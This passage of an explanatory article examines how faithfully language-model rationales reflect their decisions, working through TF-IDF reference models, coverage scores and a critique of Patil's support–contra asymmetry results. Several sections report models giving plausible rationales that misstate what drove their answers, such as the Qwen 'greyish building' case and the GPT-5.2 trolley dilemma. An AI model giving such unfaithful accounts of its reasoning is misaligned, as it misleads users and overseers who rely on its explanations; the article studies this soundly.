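# Checking language model rationales against the features of transparent models

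## Rationales, predictive features and faithfulness

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Users can ask it to sort documents into categories and to explain each label in a few sentences of ordinary language, called a rationale. The model computes its labels from billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons, so people who rely on the labels are interested in rationales as a possible explanation. Whether rationales explain how the model chose its labels remains an open question in explainable AI, the field that studies how people can understand the outputs of machine learning systems.

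One way to check a language model's rationales is to compare them with a second model that is simple enough for a person to read. Researchers train the second model on the same task, list the words in a given text that are important to its prediction, and count how many of those words the rationale mentions. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) applied this check to the language model DeepSeek-R1 on news items, film reviews and short descriptions of entities such as companies and albums. He concluded that rationales follow the predictive words in a text "rather than functioning purely as a post-hoc narrative" (a story composed to fit the answer). He also cautioned that the score measures agreement with an outside standard and does not directly measure faithfulness to the language model's own process. These two statements may conflict, depending on what a rationale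 has to get right to be faithful.

### A headline with two possible labels

A news archive could file the invented headline "Chip maker's shares fall after satellite launch delay" under Business or Science/Technology, and its editors chose Business. A language model, asked to label the headline and give a reason, also returns Business. Its rationale is that the item reports a fall in a company's share price, which is financial news, and that the launch delay is only the cause.

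The request can ask for the label and the explanation in either order. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls it predict-then-explain when the label comes first, and explain-then-predict, better known as chain of thought, when the model writes its reasoning first.

### Features, weights and attributions

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use, expressed as a number. For text the simplest features are words: the feature "shares" has the value 1 if the word occurs in the headline and 0 if it does not. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature, a number that training fixes. It multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the products, usually together with a constant. Suppose that a classifier for the archive has a constant of zero, that a positive total means Business and a negative total means Science/Technology,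 and that training produced these (invented) weights:

| Word | shares | maker | fall | delay | chip | launch | satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +2.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

The total is 3.2 − 2.6 = +0.6, so the classifier predicts Business. If it is a logistic regression, a common kind of linear classifier, the total also gives Business a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or about 65 per cent. "Shares" and "maker" are supporting features for Business, and "satellite", "launch" and "chip" are contradicting features. For Science/Technology, the roles would be reversed.

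This classifier does nothing else, and a reader can redo the sum by hand. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that a person can directly see how models such as linear regression and small decision trees work, while deep neural networks, including language models, need a further method to explain their outputs. A reference model is a readable model that researchers use to score rationales. Its reference features are the words it treats as important for a given case, and coverage is the share of those words that the rationale mentions.

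Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number that estimates how much it contributed to one particular output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, SHAP, which builds on an idea from game theory about dividing a joint gain fairly among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order of adding them. The resulting numbers sum exactly to the difference between the actual output and the average.

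For a linear classifier with independent features, the procedure reduces to multiplying the feature's weight by the difference between its value and its average. If "shares" occurs in a tenth of the archive's headlines, its attribution here is 2.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.16. There is no such shortcut for a language model. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Transparent AI* that the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of features, and that it is unclear what should replace a word the method removes.

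### Convincing reasons and true reports

The standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

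Suppose that the language model labelled the headline Business because of the phrase "Chip maker's", which occurs mostly in market reports in its training text. The rationale about the share price would still satisfy any editor, and it is a good reason for filing the item under Business, but it is false as an account of what led the model to its answer. An editor who believed it would expect "Chip maker's satellite reaches orbit" to get a different label, since that headline doesn't mention a share price, but the model would label it Business too.

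Siegel and colleagues give a real case of this kind. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a sentence in which an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8 per cent of its probability on "neutral", meaning that the sentence leaves the matter open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it put 93.8 per cent on the answer that the man must be outdoors. Its new rationale, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, was reasonable, but it did not mention "greyish", which no human reader would have guessed had changed the answer.

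Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give a moral example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They presented GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which a vehicle kills four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. The model chose to stay on course, and its rationale was that one should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men would die in both cases. The principle in its rationale is reasonable, but it does not describe how the model was choosing.

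Mayne and colleagues also estimated how common such failures are. They tested whether rationales from 18 models helped other models predict the original model's answers to similar cases. The rationales helped on average, achieving between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement, depending on the model. For between 5 and 15 per cent of the rationales, however, all five predicting models were wrong. Some of these failures reflect answers that vary from run to run, but random variation did not account for most of the shortfall in the two models they checked for this. This evidence suggests that rationales are informative on average, but that a single rationale can read well and still be misleading.

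Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model can faithfully explain an incorrect answer. If the language model had filed the headline under Science/Technology because of "satellite", and given "satellite" as its reason, the rationale would be faithful even though the label was wrong. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want any test of faithfulness to exclude people's judgements of how good an explanation is and the correct labels supplied by people. Both bring in a human view of what the model ought to have done.

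They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that marks parts of a text as important. It marks random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with the better-looking markings and would do better at their task, even though the markings would give no true information about how the system works.

Experiments can measure the two properties separately. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four language models whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. When a model answered correctly, they asked it which words had supported its answer. They measured plausibility by comparing these words with those marked by human annotators. On the English sentences, three of the four models scored 0.53 to 0.60, where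 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An attribution method that traces the output back through the network showed little or no agreement with the annotators.

To measure faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words and recorded the probability that the model then gave to its answer. The words chosen by the models, the attribution method and the human annotators were all about equally faithful, despite the large difference in plausibility. The result for the annotators is perhaps more important here, because they picked words without knowing how the models worked, and those words mattered to the models about as much as the words the models had named themselves. A person or a model can apparently name words that matter by knowing the task.

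These measurements are all indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness is too strict a test, because a short explanation of a long computation always loses something. They would rather ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

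### Reasons written after the answer

A post-hoc narrative is a rationale composed to fit an answer that the model reached for other reasons. A rationale written after its label can still be faithful. For example, if a language model answers Business because of the word "shares" and then writes that the item is about shares, the rationale correctly gives the reason for the answer.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A rationale is causally faithful if the answer depended on it, which is possible only if the rationale came first. It is explanatorily faithful if it describes the decision accurately, which a rationale written afterwards can also do. The check against a reference model bears on explanatory faithfulness, if it bears on faithfulness at all.

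Writing the reasons first also does not guarantee that they contributed to the answer, because a model can settle on its answer beforehand. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that reason in writing before they answer. It reports that on some tasks a simple linear probe could read the final answer from this activity before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did.

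Some evidence also suggests that late reasoning and unfaithful reasoning occur on different questions. A usual sign of late reasoning is that the model gives the same answer with and without the reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern mostly on questions where the model already leaned strongly towards one answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where the model leaned only weakly.

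Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a late rationale could be true other than by luck, because in their view a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that when they replaced each model's rationale with one that a different model had written for the same answer, predictions of the first model's behaviour became worse by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on their scale. This suggests that models have some self-knowledge, but the advantage of a model's own rationales is small, and most of the rationales' usefulness remained when a different model had written them.

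### Three things a list of important features can describe

Someone who holds a list of important words and wants to judge a rationale by it has to know what the words are important for. There are three candidates: the cues that predict the true label, the features that the reference model uses, and the features that the language model uses. For the headline the lists could look like this, if the language model relies on "Chip maker's" as supposed above:

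| What the list describes | Words for Business | Words for Science/Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Cues that predict the editors' label | shares, fall | satellite, launch, chip |
| Features that the reference model uses most | shares, maker | satellite, launch, chip |
| Features that the language model uses | chip maker's | none |

The word "fall" shows how the cues in the data can differ from the features of the reference model. A headline containing "fall" may well be more likely to be Business, but if "fall" rarely appears without "shares", a classifier can put nearly all the weight on "shares" and lose almost no accuracy.

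In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) illustrated this difference with a linear model trained on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. One version of SHAP breaks the links between features before it assigns credit, and it gave body mass index none. Another version, which respects the correlations in the data, gave body mass index some credit anyway, because heavier people tend to have larger waists.

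Chen and colleagues think neither version is wrong, because people want attributions for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant needs an attribution that is true to the model, because it shows what the bank's model responds to. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares little about the particular model and wants an attribution that is true to the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses these terms to set out the same choice.

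Chen and colleagues had one model and one set of data. The check on rationales involves both a reference model and a language model, but faithfulness concerns only the language model. A rationale from the language model is faithful if it describes what that model used. An accurate list of the archive's predictive words describes the archive, and an accurate list of the reference model's weights describes the reference model. The reference model also learned from the editors' labels, which are the kind of human standard that Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep out of tests of faithfulness.

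Drawing conclusions about the language model from the reference model therefore requires an extra premise, most obviously that two models which give the same answers reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar premise among the assumptions behind existing tests, but Herrewijnen and colleagues object that models with similar accuracy can give substantially different explanations. In the example, both models answer Business, one mainly because of "shares" and the other because of "Chip maker's". Training a surrogate model on the language model's answers instead of the editors' labels is an attempt to narrow this gap.

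The gap affects the score. The rationale about the falling share price includes the strongest Business word on the reference model's list, but it does not accurately report the basis for the language model's answer. A truthful rationale would cite only "Chip maker's". It would miss "shares" and include "chip", which counts against Business in the reference model.

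## How a rationale is scored against a linear model, and what the scores were

Patil published his check in two versions. In the first, from October 2025, he called it RACE and presented it as a measure of how completely a rationale covers the predictive words in a text. The second, *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, focuses on how rationales for correct and wrong answers differ. In both, Patil uses a linear classifier as the reference model and scores each rationale against two short lists, one of words that count toward a class and one of words that count against it.

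### Listing the words for and against a class

The first version uses logistic regression as the reference model, and the second adds a linear support vector machine (SVM). Both models classify using a weighted sum, but SVM training chooses weights that separate the classes by a wide margin, while logistic regression training chooses weights that give good probabilities.

Both models take TF-IDF values as input instead of the ones and zeros of the earlier example. TF-IDF is short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". A word's value increases with the number of times it occurs in the text and decreases with the number of texts that contain it. Patil computed these values with a widely used software library, whose default formula appears in scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfTransformer*:

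TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ( ln[ (1 + n) / (1 + df(t)) ] + 1 )

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the text d, n is the number of texts in the collection, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain t. The library then divides all the values for a text by the same number, so that their squares add up to 1. Without this step, long texts would have larger values because they contain more words.

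If 10 per cent of the archive's headlines contain "shares" and 0.5 per cent contain "satellite", the formula gives about ln 10 + 1 = 3.3 for "shares" and ln 200 + 1 = 6.3 for "satellite" in the earlier headline, "Chip maker's shares fall after satellite launch delay". With the invented frequencies in the table below, and with "after" left out as too common to be useful, the library would divide every value by 13.3, giving 0.25 for "shares" and 0.47 for "satellite".

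A word's contribution to a class is its TF-IDF value multiplied by its coefficient (another name for its weight) for that class:

contribution of word j to class c = x(j) × w(c, j)

The coefficients here are also invented, and they give contributions that round to the weights in the earlier example.

| Word | Share of headlines | TF-IDF value | Coefficient for Business | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
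| shares | 10% | 0.25 | +9.7 | +2.4 |
| maker | 2% | 0.37 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| fall | 5% | 0.30 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| delay | 1% | 0.42 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| chip | 1% | 0.42 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| launch | 2% | 0.37 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| satellite | 0.5% | 0.47 | −2.7 | −1.3 |

The coefficient of "shares" is more than three times the size of that of "satellite", but its contribution is less than twice as large, because "satellite" is the rarer word and has the higher value. A word not in the text contributes nothing, so it cannot be on either list.

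Patil ranks the words of each text by their contributions and keeps the strongest supporting and contradicting ones. With more than two classes, each word has a separate coefficient for each class, so its sign depends on which class the researcher asks about. In the first version, Patil takes the five strongest words overall and then splits them by sign. In the second, he takes up to k supporting and up to k contradicting words, with k = 5 in his main results.

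### Scoring one rationale

Each list gives one score for the rationale:

support coverage = supporting features that the rationale mentions / all supporting features on the list

contradiction coverage = contradicting features that the rationale mentions / all contradicting features on the list

Suppose the language model answers Business and gives the rationale "a company's shares dropped after a delayed launch". Most editors would accept this as a fair reason. But the rationale repeats only one of the headline's four supporting words exactly, "shares", so support coverage is 1/4. It uses "dropped" for "fall", "delayed" for "delay", and "company" for "chip maker". It also contains one of the three contradicting words, "launch", so contradiction coverage is 1/3. By these measures, the rationale covers a larger share of the evidence against Business than of the evidence for it.

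"Launch" counts against the rationale even though it appears only as background to the fall in the share price, because the count does not depend on how a word is used. A more careful rationale, such as "although the item mentions a satellite launch, its subject is a company's shares", would have a contradiction coverage of 2/3 because it mentions the opposing evidence in order to discount it.

The score also counts every word on a list equally. "Shares" provides 2.4 of the 3.2 points in favour of Business, and "delay" provides 0.1, but omitting either one lowers the score by the same amount. If each word counted in proportion to its contribution, support coverage would be 0.75 instead of 0.25, and contradiction coverage would be 0.27 instead of 0.33. The rationale would then appear to follow the evidence well.

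The number of words on the lists has a similar effect, since shorter lists keep only the words with the largest contributions:

| Words taken from the headline | Support coverage | Contradiction coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One of each sign | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Two of each sign | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Up to five of each sign | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Five in all, then split by sign | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Every row uses the same text, classifier and rationale. Patil reports that his main pattern holds at several values of k, which suggests that averages over many texts don't depend heavily on that choice. But for a single short text, the choice of k can determine whether a rationale seems to be based on the right words.

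### What counts as a mention

Patil's first version uses three matching rules. Exact matching looks for the feature as a string of characters, token-aware matching compares the feature with the separate words of the rationale, and edit-distance matching also accepts words with similar spellings. The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The distance from "delay" to "delayed" is 2, so a rule that allows two edits would count them as a match and raise the support coverage of the example from 1/4 to 2/4.

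The edit distance between "fall" and "dropped" is 7, because the words have no letters in common. A tolerance high enough to accept this pair would accept almost anything. Even a tolerance of one edit would match "fall" with "full", or "good" with "food" in a film review. A tolerance of two would match "happy" with "unhappy", which has the opposite meaning.

The first version found that edit-distance matching increased coverage, and Patil took this as a sign that rationales often contain paraphrases of the classifier's features. The increase is weak evidence for that, because identical words have an edit distance of zero, so a rule that accepts small distances keeps every whole-word match and can only add more. The added matches will include inflected forms such as "delayed", which are real mentions, and accidental resemblances, but rarely synonyms. A long rationale offers more chances for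 both real mentions and accidental resemblances. Patil acknowledges that edit distance cannot fully capture whether words mean the same thing, and suggests that later work compare meanings using word representations learned from context.

### Copying, chance and length

Coverage does not penalize a rationale for the other words it contains. A rationale that copied the whole text would mention every word on both lists and score 1 on both measures while explaining nothing, so high support coverage alone does not show that an explanation is good.

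One remedy is a random-word baseline. For each text, a researcher would count how many of its words the rationale repeats, draw the same number of words at random from the text, and score them the same way. The example rationale repeats two of the headline's seven content words, "shares" and "launch". Two of the seven drawn at random would on average cover 2/7, or 0.29, of the supporting list and the same fraction of the contradicting list. The real rationale scored 0.25 and 0.33, which is about what chance would give.

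This baseline would be most useful for interpreting the level of coverage. A rationale can easily repeat half the words in a one-sentence description, but it repeats only a small fraction of the words in a film review several hundred words long. An average coverage of 0.5 could therefore be close to chance for the descriptions and far above it for the reviews.

A length baseline would also help interpret the comparison between correct and wrong answers. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer rationales for one group, those rationales would tend to mention more words from both lists. A researcher could compare correct and wrong answers whose rationales repeat equally many words from the text, and see how much of the difference remains. However, length alone is unlikely to explain Patil's results for news items, reviews and entity descriptions. It would push both kinds of coverage in the same direction,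 but wrong answers had lower support coverage and higher contradiction coverage than correct ones.

### Comparing correct and wrong answers

Patil calls this pattern support–contra asymmetry. To measure it, he sorts the items by whether the language model's label agrees with the label in the data set, and averages the coverage in each group. He then takes the differences:

Δsupport = mean support coverage for correct answers − mean support coverage for wrong answers

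Δcontra = mean contradiction coverage for correct answers − mean contradiction coverage for wrong answers

Δ* = Δsupport − Δcontra

If rationales for correct answers mention more supporting words than those for incorrect answers, Δsupport is positive. If they mention fewer contradicting words, Δcontra is negative, and subtracting it makes Δ* larger. A model that always copied the whole text would have a Δ* of zero, since every score in both groups would be 1. In this respect Δ* is a better measure than coverage alone, but it is calculated over a set of rationales, so it can't be used to judge a single one.

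Patil puts a bootstrap interval around each difference to estimate how much it would vary with other items of the same kind. A program repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing items, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance in the selection of items is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

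### The three main data sets

The second version covers DeepSeek-R1's answers on three data sets. The table's counts of wrong answers follow from the reported data set sizes and accuracies.

| Data set | Items | Accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 | Wrong answers implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology (entity descriptions) | 70,000 | 96.9% | about 2,170 |
| AG News (news items) | 7,458 | 84.7% | about 1,141 |
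| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 96.5% | about 875 |

WikiOntology appears to be the dataset better known as the DBpedia ontology data. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) introduced that dataset, which was built from the titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles. It has 70,000 test items and 14 classes. Patil gives the same number of test items for WikiOntology but counts 15 classes. The same paper introduced the usual AG News test set, which has four classes and 7,600 items, 142 more than Patil used.

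Zhang and colleagues also trained logistic regression on TF-IDF values for both tasks, and their results indicate how accurate such a reference model can be. With single words as features, it was wrong on 10.36 per cent of AG News items and 2.63 per cent of DBpedia items. Adding sequences of up to five words reduced the errors to 7.64 and 1.31 per cent. In Patil's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 15.3 and 3.1 per cent. The linear models were trained on 120,000 labelled news items and 560,000 labelled descriptions, so they had ample opportunity to learn how each collection assigns its labels.

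If Patil's reference model was about as accurate as theirs, it correctly labelled at least a third to a half of the AG News items that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. On those items, the words in the text favoured a different label from the one DeepSeek-R1 had to justify, however it had reached its answer.

Some IMDB answers scored as wrong may be right, because some of the official labels are doubtful. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to pick out 1,310 of the 25,000 test reviews as possibly mislabelled and showed each one to five paid workers. For 725 reviews, or 2.9 per cent of the test set, fewer than three workers agreed with the official label. A majority chose the opposite label for 173 of these, and there was no majority for the other 552.

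Those 725 disputed reviews are a large number compared with the 875 wrong answers that Patil's accuracy implies. DeepSeek-R1 probably did not disagree with the official label on all of them. But if it gave the workers' preferred label for the 173 clear cases, about a fifth of its supposed errors were correct answers. Their rationales would then belong in the group for correct answers, and misplacing them would probably make the measured asymmetry smaller than the true one. The reviews that divided the workers probably contain both praise and criticism, so even a rationale that summarised one of them fairly would mention words from both lists.

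### The results

With logistic regression, token matching and k = 5, rationales for correct answers on WikiOntology mentioned an average of 51.5% of the supporting features, which are words that weighed in favour of the label in the reference model. Rationales for wrong answers mentioned 30.2%. For contradicting features, which weighed against the label, the averages were 12.0% for correct answers and 21.1% for wrong ones.

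The first version gives the following differences for four data sets, with token matching and 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Data set | Δsupport | Δcontra | Δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | +0.213 (0.143 to 0.280) | −0.090 (−0.175 to −0.013) | 0.304 (0.201 to 0.409) |
| AG News | +0.062 (0.047 to 0.077) | −0.092 (−0.107 to −0.078) | 0.154 (0.133 to 0.175) |
| IMDB | +0.031 (0.019 to 0.042) | −0.016 (−0.027 to −0.006) | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.062) |
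| GoEmotions | +0.016 (−0.021 to 0.053) | +0.002 (−0.028 to 0.033) | 0.014 (−0.034 to 0.059) |

The asymmetry is clear in the first three data sets, but its size and source vary. On WikiOntology, most of it comes from the supporting words that rationales for wrong answers leave out. On AG News, the larger part comes from the contradicting words they include. On IMDB, both differences are small.

Even on AG News, the support coverage of a single rationale says little about whether the answer is correct. The difference of 0.062 between correct and wrong answers is easy to detect across thousands of news items, but it is only roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of support coverage. That standard deviation is about 0.24, estimated from the width of the interval and the number of wrong answers, assuming that support coverage varies about as much among correct answers as among wrong ones.

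The IMDB result also depends heavily on the matching rule. Changing only the definition of a mention, from token matching to exact matching, raises Δsupport from 0.031 to 0.118 and Δ* from 0.047 to 0.163, and the intervals for the two Δ* values are far apart. On WikiOntology and AG News the two rules give almost the same Δ*, so the problem seems to be specific to the reviews. Whether the asymmetry is weaker for film reviews than for news therefore depends on the rule, since with exact matching the reviews have a slightly larger Δ* than the news items (0.163 against 0.153).

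On GoEmotions, a collection of short online comments labelled with fine-grained emotions, the asymmetry was not statistically significant in the first version under either rule. With exact matching, rationales for correct answers mentioned more supporting features, by 0.067, but the interval for Δ* included zero (−0.004 to 0.098). The estimates for contradicting features, which are usually negative, were slightly positive but also compatible with no difference.

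The asymmetry may still exist for emotions. The interval with token matching extends to 0.059, so the effect could be as large as the one for IMDB. Five words may also be a poor summary of the evidence for an emotion, and Patil notes that such a short list can miss signals spread over many words. The second version leaves out GoEmotions and describes the pattern as consistent across its three data sets. That is accurate, but a reader who sees only the second version will not know that Patil had tried a fourth task and found no clear asymmetry.

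The second version also reports that the pattern appears with both logistic regression and the SVM, so the result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one training procedure. A comparison with a different kind of model would add more, because these two classifiers both add up weighted TF-IDF values and learn from the same labels.

### Problems in the reporting

Several details of the two versions are hard to reconcile, starting with the number of features. The first version describes a rule that yields five words per text, and the second describes one that yields up to ten. In the example headline, this change cuts support coverage from 1/2 to 1/4. The averages over thousands of texts should change too, but the means for WikiOntology and AG News are identical in the two versions. Most likely, either one version describes the rule incorrectly or Patil carried the old figures over into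 the new paper.

The uncertainty about whether Patil took five words in all or five of each sign matters most for the contradicting features. With five in all, some texts would have no contradicting word among them, and their contradiction coverage would be zero divided by zero. A program has to leave such texts out or assign them a value. If it assigned zero, clear-cut texts would lower the average contradiction coverage, mainly among correct answers, because a language model is more often correct on clear-cut texts. Part of the asymmetry could then arise without any difference in the rationales' content. Taking five words of each sign would make texts with no contradicting word much rarer.

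A second problem is that the robustness table in the second version appears to give SVM figures for AG News and logistic regression figures for the other data sets. If so, a difference between AG News and WikiOntology in that table could come from the texts or from the different reference models. The asymmetry has the same direction with both models, so mixing them affects comparisons of its size more than the basic finding.

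The third problem concerns WikiOntology, which has the largest asymmetry and also the widest intervals, although its sample should be large enough to make them narrow. With 70,000 items and an accuracy of 96.9 per cent, there should be about 0.031 × 70,000 = 2,170 wrong answers. Coverage lies between 0 and 1, so with a mean of 0.302 its variance is at most 0.302 × (1 − 0.302) = 0.211, which it reaches only if every rationale mentions either all of the listed words or none of them. Even then, the standard error of the average over the wrong answers would be √(0.211/2,170), or about 0.01. The correct answers are so numerous that they add almost nothing to the uncertainty, so the 95 per cent interval for Δsupport should be at most about 0.04 wide.

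The reported interval, from 0.143 to 0.280, is 0.137 wide, more than three times the maximum width. A 95 per cent interval is normally about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error here is about 0.035. With that standard error and an accuracy of 96.9 per cent, there can have been at most about 180 wrong answers. That limit assumes that coverage varied as much as possible. If it varied as much as it appears to on AG News, which is more realistic, the number was closer to 50. The interval for Δcontra similarly implies a limit of about 100 wrong answers.

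This calculation assumes that each item entered the bootstrap once as an independent case, that the distribution behind the interval is roughly normal, and that the size, accuracy and interval all describe the same run. The same method gives plausible results for the other two main data sets. The interval for AG News fits 1,141 wrong answers if the standard deviation of support coverage is about 0.24, and the interval for IMDB fits 875 if it is about 0.17. The mismatch on WikiOntology is therefore probably not caused by an error in this method. Patil may have computed the intervals, and perhaps the averages too, on a much smaller sample than the 70,000 items he reports.

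The WikiOntology asymmetry would still be statistically significant in that case, because its interval already reflects the actual sample size and excludes zero. The size of the asymmetry would be much less certain than 70,000 suggests, and a reader would also need to know how Patil chose the sample.

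## What the reference model's weights measure

Coverage depends on the reference model's weights, which describe that model and not the language model. The weights can also be a poor measure of the evidence in the text, because training sometimes gives a large weight to a word unrelated to the label.

### Weights on words that are not evidence

The linear classifiers that Patil trained use pairs of adjacent words as features, as well as single words. Suppose that every Business item in the invented news archive uses "stock" once in its financial sense, and that no Science/Technology item does. Suppose also that a third of the items in each category end with the photo credit "stock photo". The credit gives no hint of the category, but it adds to the number of times that "stock" occurs. If s is the number of financial uses and d is the number of photo credits, the counts are:

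count of "stock" = x₁ = s + d

count of "stock photo" = x₂ = d

A linear classifier adds up the weighted counts:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d

The category depends on s, while d is only noise. Setting w₂ = −w₁ removes the noise, so the best predictor is x₁ − x₂. "Stock photo" therefore gets a negative weight for Business, as large as the positive weight of "stock", although it is equally common in both categories. With TF-IDF values, the two weights would differ somewhat in size, but subtracting would still improve the predictions.

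A feature like "stock photo" improves predictions without being related to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) applies the same algebra to brain recordings. In its example, one sensor picks up both the brain activity of interest and the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat.

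If a Science/Technology item about a satellite has a stock photo credit, "stock photo" would be listed as a supporting feature and "stock" as a contradicting one. Their contributions cancel, so together they don't affect the classifier's answer. A sensible rationale would discuss the satellite and mention neither feature, and leaving out "stock photo" would lower its support coverage. Sensible rationales would omit such features whether the answer was correct or wrong, so suppressors probably lower coverage in general more than they create a difference between correct and wrong answers.

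A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than the weight of the informative feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues constructed a case with two classes in which the average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ averages 0 in both. Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30, which means that one tends to be high when the other is low. The best linear classifier uses x₁ + 2x₂. Adding 2x₂ leaves the distance between the classes at 3 but reduces the variance within each class:

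1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42

The correlation with the label rises from 0.83 for x₁ alone to 0.92 for the combination. The feature with twice the weight has almost no correlation with the label (0.04 in their simulated data). They conclude that the sign of a weight does not show whether a feature is positively or negatively related to the label. Patil uses only that sign to divide features into supporting and contradicting ones.

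Weights are safe to read as evidence when the features are uncorrelated. Words rarely are, and a list that contains both "stock" and "stock photo" can't be. For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues correct for this by ranking each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the numerical example, the covariance of x₂ with x₁ + 2x₂ is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0, so the suppressor drops out. The correction would also move a predictive word with a small weight, such as "fall", up the list, so the list would describe the archive better but the reference model less accurately.

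Using SHAP instead of raw weights does not solve the problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that most of the attribution methods they studied give some importance to a suppressor when the noise in the features is correlated. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list SHAP among these methods in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) and argue that simple models have the same limitation. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may have to use age to determine whether a reading is high, and age will then have a weight.

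Suppressors may be uncommon among the strongest words of short news items, and Patil's results do not show how many there were. A researcher could get a rough estimate by counting how often a listed word's weight and its correlation with the label have opposite signs.

### Words that duplicate each other

The words "wall" and "street" and the pair "wall street" provide three features for one piece of evidence. Suppose that they always occur together in the archive, with equal values, and that the best classifier needs a total of 3 from them. It can reach that total in many ways:

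| Weights for "wall", "street" and "wall street" | Total | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, −1, −1 | 3 | 27 | 7 |

All three versions give the same predictions, so the choice between them depends on the penalty on large weights that training usually includes. A penalty on squared weights favours the equal split. A penalty on absolute weights rules out the version with negative weights but is the same for the other two.

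When the weight is split equally, "Wall Street" takes up three of the five places on a list of supporting features. A rationale that mentions Wall Street gets credit for all three, while one that makes the same point with "the stock market" gets none. If one feature had all the weight, the two rationales would differ by only one place. A short explanation normally gives one of several clues that support the same conclusion, and coverage counts the others as omissions.

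### Habits of a particular collection

A word can also truly predict the label without being a good reason for it. Suppose the archive bought most of its Business items from one news agency, whose name appears in the text. The name is not a suppressor, because it is related to the label. But it predicts the label only because of how the archive bought its items, and no editor would file an item under Business because that name appears in it. Researchers call such a pattern a dataset artifact. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues mention a well-known image case in which a watermark was associated with the label and models could use it instead of the picture's content.

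Patil trained the reference model on the same data set that DeepSeek-R1 labelled, because a word may signal a positive review in one collection and be neutral or rare in another. This is a sensible choice, but it means that the weights partly describe the collection and that the list can include the collection's artifacts.

If a rationale omits the agency's name, the language model may never have learned the connection, in which case the omission is accurate. Or the model may have relied on the connection, in which case the rationale leaves out a real cause of the answer. Coverage is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information about what the language model itself uses.

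### Loan decisions by four models

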